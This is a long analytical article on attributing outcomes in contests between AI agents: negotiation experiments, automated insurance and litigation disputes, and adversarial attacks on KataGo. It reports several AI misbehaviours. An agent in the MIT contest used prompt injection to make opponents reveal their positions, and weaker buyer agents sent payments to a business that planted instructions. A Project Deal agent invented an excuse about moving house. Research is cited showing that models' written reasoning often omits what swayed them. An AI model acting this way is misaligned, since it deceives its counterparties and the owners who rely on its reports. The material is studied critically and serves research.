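The experiment supports attributing the average price gap to Haiku, but not the $27 difference on this bike. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same two agents might have agreed on another price at a second attempt. The buyer's agent may also have seen different offers in the two runs. To find out whether Haiku caused the lower price, an investigator would have to restart the negotiation many times from the same point with each model and compare the prices. If Haiku often got $60 as well, the $38 price was mostly due to bad luck.

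When Opus sold a lab-grown ruby, it asked for $60, and several interested buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku asked for $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. The opening price seems to explain the difference, but the number of buyers also differed. Having Haiku open at $60 would test whether the opening price was the cause.

### What people with the weaker agent noticed

The ruby's owner could read the whole transcript of its $35 sale and find nothing wrong, because the buying agent haggled, the selling agent conceded a little, and both followed the rules. The evidence that the ruby could have sold for $65 came from another run of the experiment.

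The survey suggests that people missed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Satisfaction was 0.22 points higher with Opus (p = 0.378). Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the mixed runs, 17 preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them and 11 preferred Haiku's results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

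This is good evidence that the gap was not obvious, but only 52 people finished the survey, and the satisfaction figures are compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.7 points. People may also have had good reasons to prefer a Haiku run, such as getting a book they wanted. However, they saw all four sets of results side by side, which no customer of a real service would.

If such gaps persist, richer people's agents could keep getting slightly better deals at other people's expense. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies, which are to give everyone a basic agent and to issue credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. The credentials would require a way to measure that ability, since owners' impressions are a poor guide to it.

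### Asking for a hard bargain

Some participants told their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others wanted them to lowball. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. When Anthropic adjusted for this, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, a difference well within the range of chance.

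This result is weaker than the one about models because people chose their own instructions. Someone who asks for a tough agent may differ from a friendlier colleague in many other ways, as the asking prices show.

In *Project Swap* (September 2026), Anthropic addressed this by varying the agents' instructions itself. Employees in six offices each gave away a book, and their agents traded the books after a five-minute chat with each employee about what they liked. The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with the employees' own on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guesswork. The agents' limited knowledge of employees' tastes hurt the results more than poor trading did. Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again made more difference than the instructions.

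Tough instructions helped slightly, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, which summarized a *Financial Times* report. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly took a book lower on their owner's list so that every agent could get one. Those agents lost by the contest's measure, though an owner who wanted to be nice to colleagues might have approved.

Instructions mattered much more in a competition that MIT researchers held in February 2025. Entrants wrote prompts for agents that all ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences between models could not account for the results. Each agent negotiated with the others over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. According to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, there were more than 180,000 negotiations in total. The researchers scored agents on the value they created jointly, the value they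 kept, the impression they left on the other side, and efficiency.

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, had another language model rate each prompt for warmth and dominance. Agents with warm prompts reached more deals. Agents with dominant prompts got more for themselves when they reached a deal, but created less value for the two sides combined. The best all-round prompt contained instructions to work out the agent's goals, its price limits and what the other side probably wanted before making an offer. Its agent reached a deal 81 percent of the time and ranked in the top 7 percent for value kept.

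These explanations describe strategies a rival could copy. But the researchers did not assign warmth at random, and the people who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways, so the results can be securely credited only to the prompt as a whole. The contrast with Project Deal is less puzzling given that these entrants tested and refined their prompts, while Anthropic's staff mostly expressed a preference in a short interview.

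### What decided the larger contests

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested nine models as buyers and sellers against each other and against themselves. The agents haggled over 50 products, including electronics, cars and houses, with five different budgets. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's knew the wholesale cost. With DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model, the results on 39 deals that all the pairings completed were:

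| Weaker model | As buyer, paid | As seller, received |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% more | 14.1% less |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 2.1% more | 7.6% less |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 1.1% more | 6.9% less |

Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself as their baseline. In their experiment, a weak model did far more damage as a seller than as a buyer, whereas in Project Deal the two roles mattered about equally. The rules may explain the difference, since in Zhu and colleagues' setup the buyer always made the first offer and only the seller had a cost to cover.

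Speed decided many of the contests in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market at Microsoft. Agents for up to 100 customers chose among 300 restaurants or contractors, and an agent did well if it found a business that met all its customer's requirements at a low price. But the agents accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, and hardly ever the third. In most tests, being first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as being third.

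A business that replied third would see only that it had lost the sale, and might cut its prices instead of getting the faster server it needed. When customers' agents saw 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that longer lists led agents to contact unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers.

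Some newer studies use a fixed opponent to find out what caused a result. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) has each model bargain against a program that reacts in the same way to all of them, so differences in the result must come from the model. Doubao 2.0 Pro closed its deals in about two rounds with a surplus score of 0.55, while Claude Opus 4.6 took more than four rounds and scored at least 0.75. Patience therefore seems to explain part of the difference.

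Patience may bring smaller gains when both sides are patient. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models bargained over supply contracts and reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers. When delay carried a cost, the models kept 66 percent of the available value, while the rational bargainers kept 96 percent.

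*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) also found that the model mattered more than the opponent. Its 18 models ran a simulated shop and haggled with six types of supplier. On a scale where accepting the supplier's first quote scores 0.50, Kimi K2.6 scored 0.596 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.811. Average scores varied about four times as much between models as between types of supplier. But a model's rank could move by up to 13 places depending on the supplier, so a shop owner could not rely on an average ranking to choose a model for a particular negotiation.

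### Asking the agent why

An owner who wants to know why an agent agreed to $35 could ask it, or read the reasoning that many models write before they act, but an exchange in Project Deal shows that what an agent writes about itself may be untrue. One employee's agent, arranging for someone to spend a day with a dog, apologized for a slow reply by writing that it had been busy moving into a new place. The excuse was fluent and relevant, but the agent had made it up. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online.

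Researchers can test a model's stated reasons by planting a cause for its answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

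Later in 2025, the evaluation group METR found more encouraging results. When a model could use a hint only by working through it in writing, its written reasoning nearly always showed that it had used the hint. In a negotiation, a model's written arithmetic about delivery costs would therefore deserve more trust than its failure to mention an opening price, because the price can sway its answer without any written working.

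Opening prices seem to sway agents. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), language models negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, color and warranty. Each agent had private priorities, and in some trials the researchers gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities. A skilled negotiator would use such a list to trade terms they cared little about for terms they cared a lot about.

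In their written reasoning, the agents identified the other side's priorities early and accurately. Yet when only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had it. The seller's agent tended to give the buyer what the buyer wanted without getting enough in return. The final agreement followed the first price offered much more closely than either side's priorities. Making agents write down what they would give and ask for before each offer made single moves look more strategic but did not make the final deals more efficient.

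That reasoning can mislead even if all of it is true. Someone who read only the seller's notes would see a well-informed negotiator and expect it to win. To find out what drove the price, the researchers had to compare many negotiations, just as Anthropic had to compare many owners. Stated reasons still give investigators guesses to test. If an agent attributes a low price to the bike's tires, an investigator can change the condition of the tires in the listing and run the sale again.

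### Rules an owner can check

Some failures are visible in a single deal. For example, a buyer's agent that exceeds its budget has broken an instruction, whatever the reason. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes one of Zhu and colleagues' negotiations, in which a user had $500 to spend on a $1,000 iPhone and the agent bought it for $900. The smaller Qwen model exceeded its budget in nearly 12 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in less than 2 percent.

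Large budgets caused a different failure. Agents often told the seller how much they could spend, although their instructions discouraged it, and some then paid more than the retail price. An owner can find this in the transcript too. But an agent needs to know its owner's limits to bargain well, and *Who Should Know What?* (2026) treats what agents should share as a design problem.

Prompt injection, in which one agent plants instructions for another in its messages, also leaves a trace, so a marketplace could ban the tactic and search messages for it. The agent that kept the most value in the MIT competition used it to make opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever they then offered worse terms than they had revealed, it asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" Opponents rated the experience of negotiating with it near the bottom of the field. In the Microsoft market, weaker models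 acting as buyers often sent all their payments to the business that planted instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always ignored them.

Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers serve a client while still reaching fair results, according to ifeng, and is studying what norms should govern negotiations between agents. It has also explored having users sign a document that sets out an agent's task and the rules it must follow. A signed $500 limit would give the iPhone buyer a clear case against paying $900, but such a document would do little for the ruby's owner, whose agent asked for too little without breaking any rule.

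The size of that disadvantage in a real market is still uncertain. Project Deal's participants were volunteers from one AI company, who used money from their employer to trade with colleagues they would see again. Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive, and it has since released stronger models than the two it compared. A merchant with a better agent and thousands of customers would have much more reason to exploit the advantage than these volunteers had.

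## Automated litigation

By late 2026, people on both sides of insurance and legal disputes were using AI to write their arguments, and one large arbitration body was using it to draft decisions. But humans still sign the filings and issue the rulings, and no court appears to let two AI systems argue a case without human help. Researchers have studied such contests only in simulations, where it can be hard to tell which agent is the best litigator.

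### AI on both sides

Arguments over American health insurance come closest to an automated dispute. Many insurers require prior authorization, so they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, cite a 2024 survey of large insurers in which 37 percent used AI for prior authorization and 44 percent for deciding claims. Doctors' offices use AI to prepare requests, pick out the denials most likely to be overturned on appeal, and draft the appeals. Patients can also use AI to fight a denial, as Semuels (2026) reports in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*.

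The law requires many health plans to have a medical professional review every denial. Mello and colleagues describe concerns that these reviews are not thorough enough, partly because an AI summary may suggest an answer before the reviewer has studied the file.

*AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) reports that about 35 percent to over 80 percent of appeals against insurance denials succeed, depending on the type of plan. People probably appeal the denials they expect to overturn, so these rates don't show that most denials are wrong. But they do mean that the number of appeals affects how many patients get treatment. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, 100 patients appeal and 82 of them win. If AI makes appealing so easy that 500 patients do it, and only 60 percent win because their cases are weaker, 300 patients get treatment instead of 82, even though the insurer's medical reasoning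 hasn't changed.

The insurer can respond by automating more of its own work. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) describes an arms race in which insurers and medical practices both profit from escalation while costs rise for the whole system. Patients often can't tell whether an insurer has used AI, because fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors when they have. As with Google's auctions, some of the missing information may come out in court. Zachary (2026), in *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*, reports that in March a federal judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict, an algorithm used in decisions about care after a hospital stay.

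In arbitration, the parties take their dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator since November 2025. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, called it the first tool from a major arbitral institution that generates awards, and reported that it was trained on more than 1,500 construction awards. Both sides must agree to use it. The program summarizes their documents, the parties correct the summaries, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft award, revises it if necessary and signs it. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 percent. The association's *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the service still covered only two-party construction disputes that could be decided on documents alone, though the association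 expected to expand it later that year.

### What it is worth to burden an opponent

Lawyers also use AI for ordinary court cases, but this may not make winning cheaper. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that the result of a lawsuit often depends on which side has the better lawyers, so when both sides become more productive, each has to do more work to reach the same result.

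Curl and colleagues point to discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Computers made documents easier to search, but there were also far more of them, and lawyers could demand huge numbers to wear down an opponent. One association of defense lawyers estimated that parties produced more than 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial. They concede that there is limited evidence on how digitization affected costs.

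A litigant can gain money by burdening an opponent. Suppose a plaintiff claims $200,000 and has a 30 percent chance of winning, so the claim is worth $60,000 on average before costs. A trial would cost the plaintiff $10,000 and the defendant $50,000, and each side pays its own lawyers. The plaintiff should accept any settlement above $50,000, and the defendant should pay anything up to $110,000. Assume they settle halfway between, at $80,000.

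| | Plaintiff accepts at least | Defendant pays at most | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | $50,000 | $110,000 | $80,000 |
| Plaintiff adds $40,000 to the defendant's costs | $50,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Defendant also adds $40,000 to the plaintiff's costs | $10,000 | $150,000 | $80,000 |

In the second row, the plaintiff gains $20,000 without improving its case. In the third, the settlement returns to its original amount, but a trial would now cost the two sides $140,000 instead of $60,000. AI could make such tactics more common by making demands cheap to write, especially if the other side still needs people to answer them.

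### Procedure as a game

*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates litigation to test whether AI agents would discover tactics like these. A plaintiff and a defendant take turns choosing from 13 actions, such as requesting documents, filing a motion, asking the judge to punish the other side, offering to settle or doing nothing. They never write legal arguments. Each side has a budget, a burden that grows as the other side makes demands, and a number representing the merits of its case. The case ends when the sides settle, a budget runs out or the simulation reaches its maximum length.

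Procedural rules are written as code, each with a condition and its effects. In the main version, a bankruptcy filing blocks motions and document requests for 60 steps. Under a separate set of tax rules, citing certain sections of the law extends a similar block by three steps.

Both judges rule partly at random and give no reasons. The permissive judge has a grant rate of 0.65 and a sanction tendency of 0.25, while the strict judge's are 0.35 and 0.70.

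Badhe tested four kinds of agent:

- The heuristic follows simple rules that Badhe wrote by hand.
- The LLM agent asks OpenAI's GPT-4o for each move.
- The contextual bandit learns which broad tactic, such as delay, pays off in which situation, and then asks GPT-4o for a move that fits.
- PPO, named after the reinforcement learning method proximal policy optimization, trains a small neural network to choose moves directly.

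PPO trained on 300 cases against the heuristic. Its reward at each step was:

0.20 × increase in opponent's burden − 0.01 × increase in own cost − 0.01 × increase in own burden

The reward also included a bonus or penalty of 5 at the end of the case. Adding 25 units to the opponent's burden was therefore worth as much as the bonus for winning, and PPO could profitably spend almost 20 units of its own money to add one unit of burden. If PPO learned to harass its opponent, these rewards would be enough to explain why, without studying the network.

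Badhe says that the agents discovered strategies nobody had programmed. This is only partly convincing, because GPT-4o's instructions included filing for bankruptcy as an example of a good move when the tactic was delay. An agent that filed for bankruptcy to gain time was following a suggestion.

### Thirty people's files

In a sample case from LegalSim, the plaintiff makes five moves:

1. It meets the defendant to discuss the case.
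2. It requests documents from 10 people's files.
3. It offers to settle for $100,000.
4. It requests documents from 12 people's files.
5. It requests documents from 8 people's files.

The defendant asks the judge for protection and files two responses to motions. Every step is lawful, and each request is moderate enough to avoid a penalty under the simulation's rules, but together they cover 30 people's files. If searching one person's files costs $5,000, an invented but plausible figure, searching them all would cost the defendant $150,000. Paying the $100,000 would be cheaper even if the defendant were certain to win at trial.

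The simulation logs every move and ruling, so an investigator could replay the case. They could also easily run the but-for test by deleting one request, repeating the case with the same random numbers and checking whether the defendant still settles. Badhe doesn't report such a test, or who won the sample case. Without the test, the chain shows how an agent can lawfully run up costs, but not that those costs decided the result.

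### The winner with a losing rating

Badhe's main results are below. The effective win rate counts a settlement as half a win. The exploit score is meant to measure how much procedural pressure an agent puts on its opponent.

| Agent | Effective win rate | Rating | Exploit score as plaintiff | Exploit score as defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 74.2% | −97.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Contextual bandit | 57.1% | 99.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
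| LLM | 43.3% | 95.9 | 15.8 | 5.5 |
| Heuristic | 25.4% | −97.9 | 40.0 | 8.3 |

PPO won most often, yet its rating is almost the same as that of the heuristic, which won least.

The ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking players from paired contests. Each agent gets a number s, and the chance that agent i beats agent j is:

1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Agents with equal ratings are equally likely to win, and an agent rated 1 point above its opponent has a 73 percent chance of winning. A computer searches for the ratings that best fit the results. These ratings are useful when agents have faced different opponents, because beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one.

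By this formula, the LLM agent's lead of 193.5 over PPO would put PPO's chance of winning at one in an 85-digit number. Perhaps Badhe rescaled the ratings. On the scale used in chess, the same gap would give PPO about a 25 percent chance.

The paper does not adequately explain the mismatch. Its paragraph on reconciling win rates with ratings omits PPO's −97.6. It suggests that an agent can earn a better rating by avoiding severe losses, although the formula uses only who won, not by how much. It also places the heuristic clearly below the others, but PPO is level with it in the table.

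### When no litigator is best

One might suspect a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Contests like this are called non-transitive, and rock-paper-scissors is the familiar example. Litigation could plausibly work the same way. Imagine a Staller that drags out cases until a Spender runs out of money, a Spender that buries a Sprinter in document requests, and a Sprinter that gets an early ruling before the Staller's delays can do any harm. Suppose each beats its favored opponent 80 percent of the time, and identical copies are evenly matched. If every program in the league plays every other equally often, their win rates are:

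| League | Staller | Spender | Sprinter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Three Spenders, one of each other | 65% | 50% | 35% |
| Three Sprinters, one of each other | 35% | 65% | 50% |

The best program in the second league is the worst in the third, though no program has changed its strategy. In the first league, every case is heavily one-sided, but Bradley-Terry ratings would be equal and would predict even odds in each one, because a single number per agent cannot describe a cycle. A client choosing a litigation program would do better to look at its record against the program the other side uses.

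The choice of opponents could easily have inflated PPO's average win rate, because PPO trained only against the heuristic. With hypothetical win rates of 90 percent against the heuristic and 44 percent against each of the other two opponents, it would average 59 percent if it faced all three equally often, but 75 percent if two thirds of its cases were against the heuristic.

But a cycle cannot explain the mismatch if every agent played every other equally often, because the order of the ratings would then have to match the order of the win rates. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry ratings always predict each agent's actual total number of wins. If PPO were rated below the bandit, the ratings would give it a worse chance than the bandit against each of the other agents and less than an even chance against the bandit itself. They would therefore predict fewer wins for PPO than for the bandit,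 but PPO had more.

An uneven league could explain why PPO ranks below the bandit and the LLM agent, but not why it ties with the heuristic, which Badhe reports that PPO beat more often than not.

PPO's reported win rate of 74.2 percent doesn't fit the rest of the paper either. Badhe writes that the bandit won at least 56 percent of the time against every opponent, that the LLM agent was clearly ahead of PPO, and that PPO had an advantage only over the heuristic. If every pair played equally often, PPO could have won at most 44 percent against the bandit, 50 percent against the LLM agent and 100 percent against the heuristic, which averages about 65 percent.

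A huge gap separates the ratings of the two agents that use GPT-4o from those of the two that don't. A fitting program produces such a gap when one group wins every recorded case against the other, because no finite gap is large enough to fit those results. But PPO could not have won 74.2 percent of its cases if it played all three opponents equally often and lost every case to two of them. Either the ratings and the win rate come from different sets of cases, or at least one of them is wrong. Each agent appears to have played 120 cases, and a list of who beat whom would probably be enough to find the problem.

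Badhe recommends that developers publish such ratings before deploying legal agents. A table of results for every pair of agents would be more useful, since anyone could calculate ratings from it and look for cycles.

### A flag that almost always goes up

LegalSim's exploit score has four parts. It adds 0.35 times the ratio of the opponent's fees to the agent's own, 0.25 times a similar ratio for burdens, and 0.25 times a measure of settlement offers made with a weak case. The last part, with a weight of 0.15, penalizes an agent that the judge sanctions. LegalSim flags a case as exploitative if the score reaches 0.6.

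The flag appeared in 95.8 percent of cases for PPO and the bandit, and in every case for the other two agents, so it barely distinguishes them. A second table gives lower rates, between 70 and 100 percent, though its average scores match those in the first. The first table may count cases in which either side reached 0.6, but this isn't stated in the paper.

LegalSim's threshold is low enough that it would flag an even case, in which neither side had put more pressure on the other. Two parties with equal fees get 0.35 from the first part of the score. If each has a burden of 9, they get 0.225 from the second part, which divides the opponent's burden by one plus the agent's own. A single settlement offer from a party with middling merits adds 0.125, bringing the total to 0.70, which is enough to flag the case.

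The very high scores may be misleading too. If an agent spends almost nothing, the ratio of its opponent's fees to its own becomes very large. For that part of the score alone to reach 40, the opponent would have to spend about 114 times as much as the agent. The heuristic could have reached its average by spending little rather than by litigating aggressively, and it lost most of its cases. The two agents with scores near 1 won the most, so if the score does measure pressure, pressure did not win cases in this simulation.

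The average score in Badhe's paper barely changed with stricter sanctions. It was 24.6 when the judge's sanction tendency was 0.10 and 25.7 when it was 0.90, with a margin of error of about 8 either way. Badhe nevertheless writes that stricter sanctions reliably lowered the scores.

### Simulated trials and real verdicts

Badhe acknowledges that LegalSim has not been compared with any real case. Other researchers have used real cases to test simulated trials in which language models play the lawyers and the judge. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents SimCourt, which takes a Chinese criminal case through five stages, from the opening formalities to the judgment. Its agents can look up laws and similar cases, and they revise their strategies after each stage.

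The researchers ran 200 real cases through SimCourt and compared its sentences with the originals. All three versions below use the same DeepSeek model:

| Correct result | Model alone | SimCourt without the trial | Full SimCourt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison term in the right legal range | 85.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| Whether to grant probation | 47.0% | 50.5% | 73.0% |
| Whether to impose a fine | 66.0% | 68.0% | 83.5% |

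The simulated trial made little difference on the prison term but a large difference on probation, where the model alone did slightly worse than a coin toss. This is a useful check, but it may be easier than it looks, because the researchers took the evidence for each case from the real court's document. That document was written after the trial, so it may omit material that the court considered unimportant.

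Three legal experts also compared transcripts of 20 real trials with simulations of the same cases, without being told which was which. Overall, they preferred the simulated judge in 95 percent of cases and the simulated prosecutor and defense attorney in all of them. Language models write more tidily than people speak, which gives the simulations an advantage when transcripts are compared and may have let the experts guess which were real. The experts also found procedural faults in the simulations. One simulated prosecutor asked leading questions, and one simulated judge accepted a signed statement without having the defendant check it, a step the real judge had taken.

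Civil cases are harder to score because a judgment may involve several claims, parties and payments. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade simulated judgments in 100 Chinese civil cases by how well they matched the real ones. Adding a simulated trial raised the average score only from 5.11 to 5.19 with the main model, Kimi K2.5, and by about a third of a point with two others. Kimi K2.5 was also the grader, so it was partly grading its own output.

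Their most interesting experiments change one thing at a time, much like the but-for test. On 30 cases, the normal score for agreement with the real judgment was 5.47. Presenting the same evidence in a different order lowered it to 5.09, and telling the judge to be impatient lowered it to 4.66. A stronger plaintiff raised it to 5.82, while a stronger defendant lowered it to 4.91. These scores don't show how often the stronger side won, but the drop with a stronger defendant suggests that a better advocate can move an AI judge away from the decision a human judge reached on the same facts.

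In some projects, the agents learn from the simulation. The lawyer agents in *AgentCourt* (2025) improved by 12.1 percent on the paper's own test after arguing 1,000 simulated civil cases against each other. In *Law in Silico* (2026), the laws themselves change as agents find ways around them.

None of these checks shows whether LegalSim's tactics would work in a real court. SimCourt's lawyers argue and LegalSim's agents can run out of money, but neither simulation includes both. To test whether costs decide cases, a simulation would need both, along with real data on what each side spent.

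### What the court file leaves out

Courts may seem the easiest of these venues to audit. Many filings are public and dated, so an outsider can check that a party met a deadline or that a case it cited exists. Judges often explain their decisions in writing, and the losing side can appeal. An advertiser who loses an auction gets nothing comparable. Published reasons can also help the next person with the same problem. Unell gives the example of an AI tool that drafts an insurance appeal in the words a California regulator used to overturn a similar denial.

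The public file covers only part of the contest. In an American federal court, document requests normally stay out of the file unless someone uses them in the case, and settlement offers are usually private. If the sample case from LegalSim took place there, the file would probably show the defendant's request for protection and the responses to motions, but not the plaintiff's offer or its three document requests. If the defendant then paid the $100,000, the case would usually end without a judge giving any reasons.

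Many cases end even earlier. More than 70 percent of defendants in American debt collection suits lose by default because they never respond, according to Curl and colleagues. The case file shows that they missed the deadline but not why. Curl and colleagues also cite a prediction that AI will increase the volume of litigation two to five times, which would leave judges less time to explain each decision. Some state courts already handle debt claims in "judgeless courtrooms."

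Even a full written judgment may not explain why one side won. A judge explains why the evidence supports that side, but not what evidence the other side could have presented if it had been able to afford another expert. An AI judge's reasons need the same caution as a bargaining agent's account of its own choices. If the order of the evidence had changed the result, readers could not learn this from a judgment that discusses only the evidence.

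This doesn't prove that cost and delay decide many cases. The most aggressive agents in LegalSim lost, assuming its exploit score is a valid measure. Economic theory gives good reason to expect the side with higher costs to settle on worse terms, but public files are a poor source for measuring how often this happens.

A court could require both sides to log every document request and what it cost to answer. American federal judges must already keep discovery in proportion to the needs of the case, and they can appoint a special master, a neutral outsider who supervises the exchange of documents. From the log, the judge or special master could see, for example, that three moderate requests together covered 30 people's files.

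Badhe suggests making a party pay when it imposes much more work on its opponent than it does itself. That rule would be easy to audit, but it has the same weakness as the exploit score. A party whose AI writes requests for almost nothing would break the rule with its first reasonable request. Limiting the total cost of discovery to a share of the amount in dispute would avoid this problem, but the side answering the requests would then have a reason to exaggerate its costs.

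## The Go program that lost to a weaker opponent

The record of a Go game includes every move, whereas a court file can leave out the offers and costs that settled a case. When one of the players is a program, researchers can also rerun the program from any point in the game and examine its internal workings. Go therefore shows what is still hard to explain when everyone has enough information.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one color form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

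### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu released KataGo in 2019, and it is the strongest Go program with public code. For any position, its neural network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The program then searches ahead. It follows a promising line of moves to a position it has not yet examined, gets the network's estimate for that position, and uses it to update the scores of the moves that led there. Each round of these steps is called a visit, and more visits generally mean stronger play.

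KataGo trained by playing against itself, and its network learned to predict which moves its search would favor and who would win. By late 2022, this training had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor.

### An opponent with one target

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

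The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and under the rules in use, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained the attacker's stones, even hopeless ones. To test this explanation, the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,600 games.

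They trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a different way to win. It also worked against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo plays above human level with only 128 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last row covers only 50 games, so the attacker's true win rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 83 percent, but any figure in that range is remarkable for an opponent this weak. A novice on the research team beat the attacker, which ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade, on a public server. The results are non-transitive, since KataGo beats professionals but loses to a program that amateurs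 can beat.

### Finding the ring

The first clue was that in games KataGo lost, it usually put its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the attacker captured a large group. The network had to be misjudging something specific, because the attacker was not gradually outplaying it.

The team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, studied the games to find out how the attacker was winning. In a typical one, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90 percent before move 10. At move 20 the attacker began building a small group that looked certain to be captured. KataGo surrounded it, and the surrounding stones joined up into a ring. From move 74 the attacker slowly surrounded the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that someone who had played for a few months might find, but it played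 elsewhere and lost the whole ring.

An investigator can test this kind of attribution by restarting the game at the last point where KataGo could still have won. In ten such positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000 visits. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, it chose a losing move in all five, even with a billion visits. The attacker had learned to make the capture unavoidable earlier. Against KataGo with 10 million visits, the last chance to escape came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the games with 1,600 visits.

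The but-for test is unusually easy to apply here because the rules of Go limit what could have happened instead. Investigators can compare the losing move with the best legal one, whereas those studying the 2010 crash had to decide what a more reasonable sale would have looked like.

Pelrine then used the explanation to win 14 of 15 games, without help from a computer, against the strongest bot available on a Go server, a version of KataGo that the team did not run. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have used the ring against several programs, and the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentions a mid-level amateur who reported success.

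Understanding the idea also made it easier to use against other programs. The attacker won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero, a strong program it had not trained against, but Pelrine used the same idea to beat Leela Zero at a setting where even top professionals normally lose.

### Why the network misjudges rings

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. The ring was complete in one position and broken in the other, but the best move and the safety of every group were the same in both. KataGo's estimates still differed dramatically, so the ring itself was causing the error.

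The clearest difference inside the network appeared at layer 26 of about 40. That layer has 256 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board, and two or three of them changed across the whole board. The same channels changed after Wu trained KataGo to resist the attack. This is evidence of where the error shows up, but Wang and colleagues caution that it may originate in earlier layers. They did not identify the calculation that goes wrong.

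One possible cause was the design of KataGo's network. It was a convolutional network, which combines information from neighboring points and passes the results from layer to layer. Wu proposed that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on larger groups. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program that used a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. An attacker retrained against it still won 78 percent of games by capturing rings.

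Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause. Wu gives a similar explanation when commenting on their results in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*. Rings rarely arise when KataGo plays itself, and they have a vast number of variants, depending on their size, what is inside them and which groups are nearby. The network apparently can't apply what it knows about ordinary groups to them. This fits the evidence, but it explains why the network had little chance to learn about rings, not how it misjudges them.

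The "gift" attack, another weakness that Tseng and colleagues found, has a more complete explanation. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops it from taking one back. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the rule changes. Since the rule almost never matters in ordinary games, Wu's best guess is that the network did not learn to account for it in this one situation.

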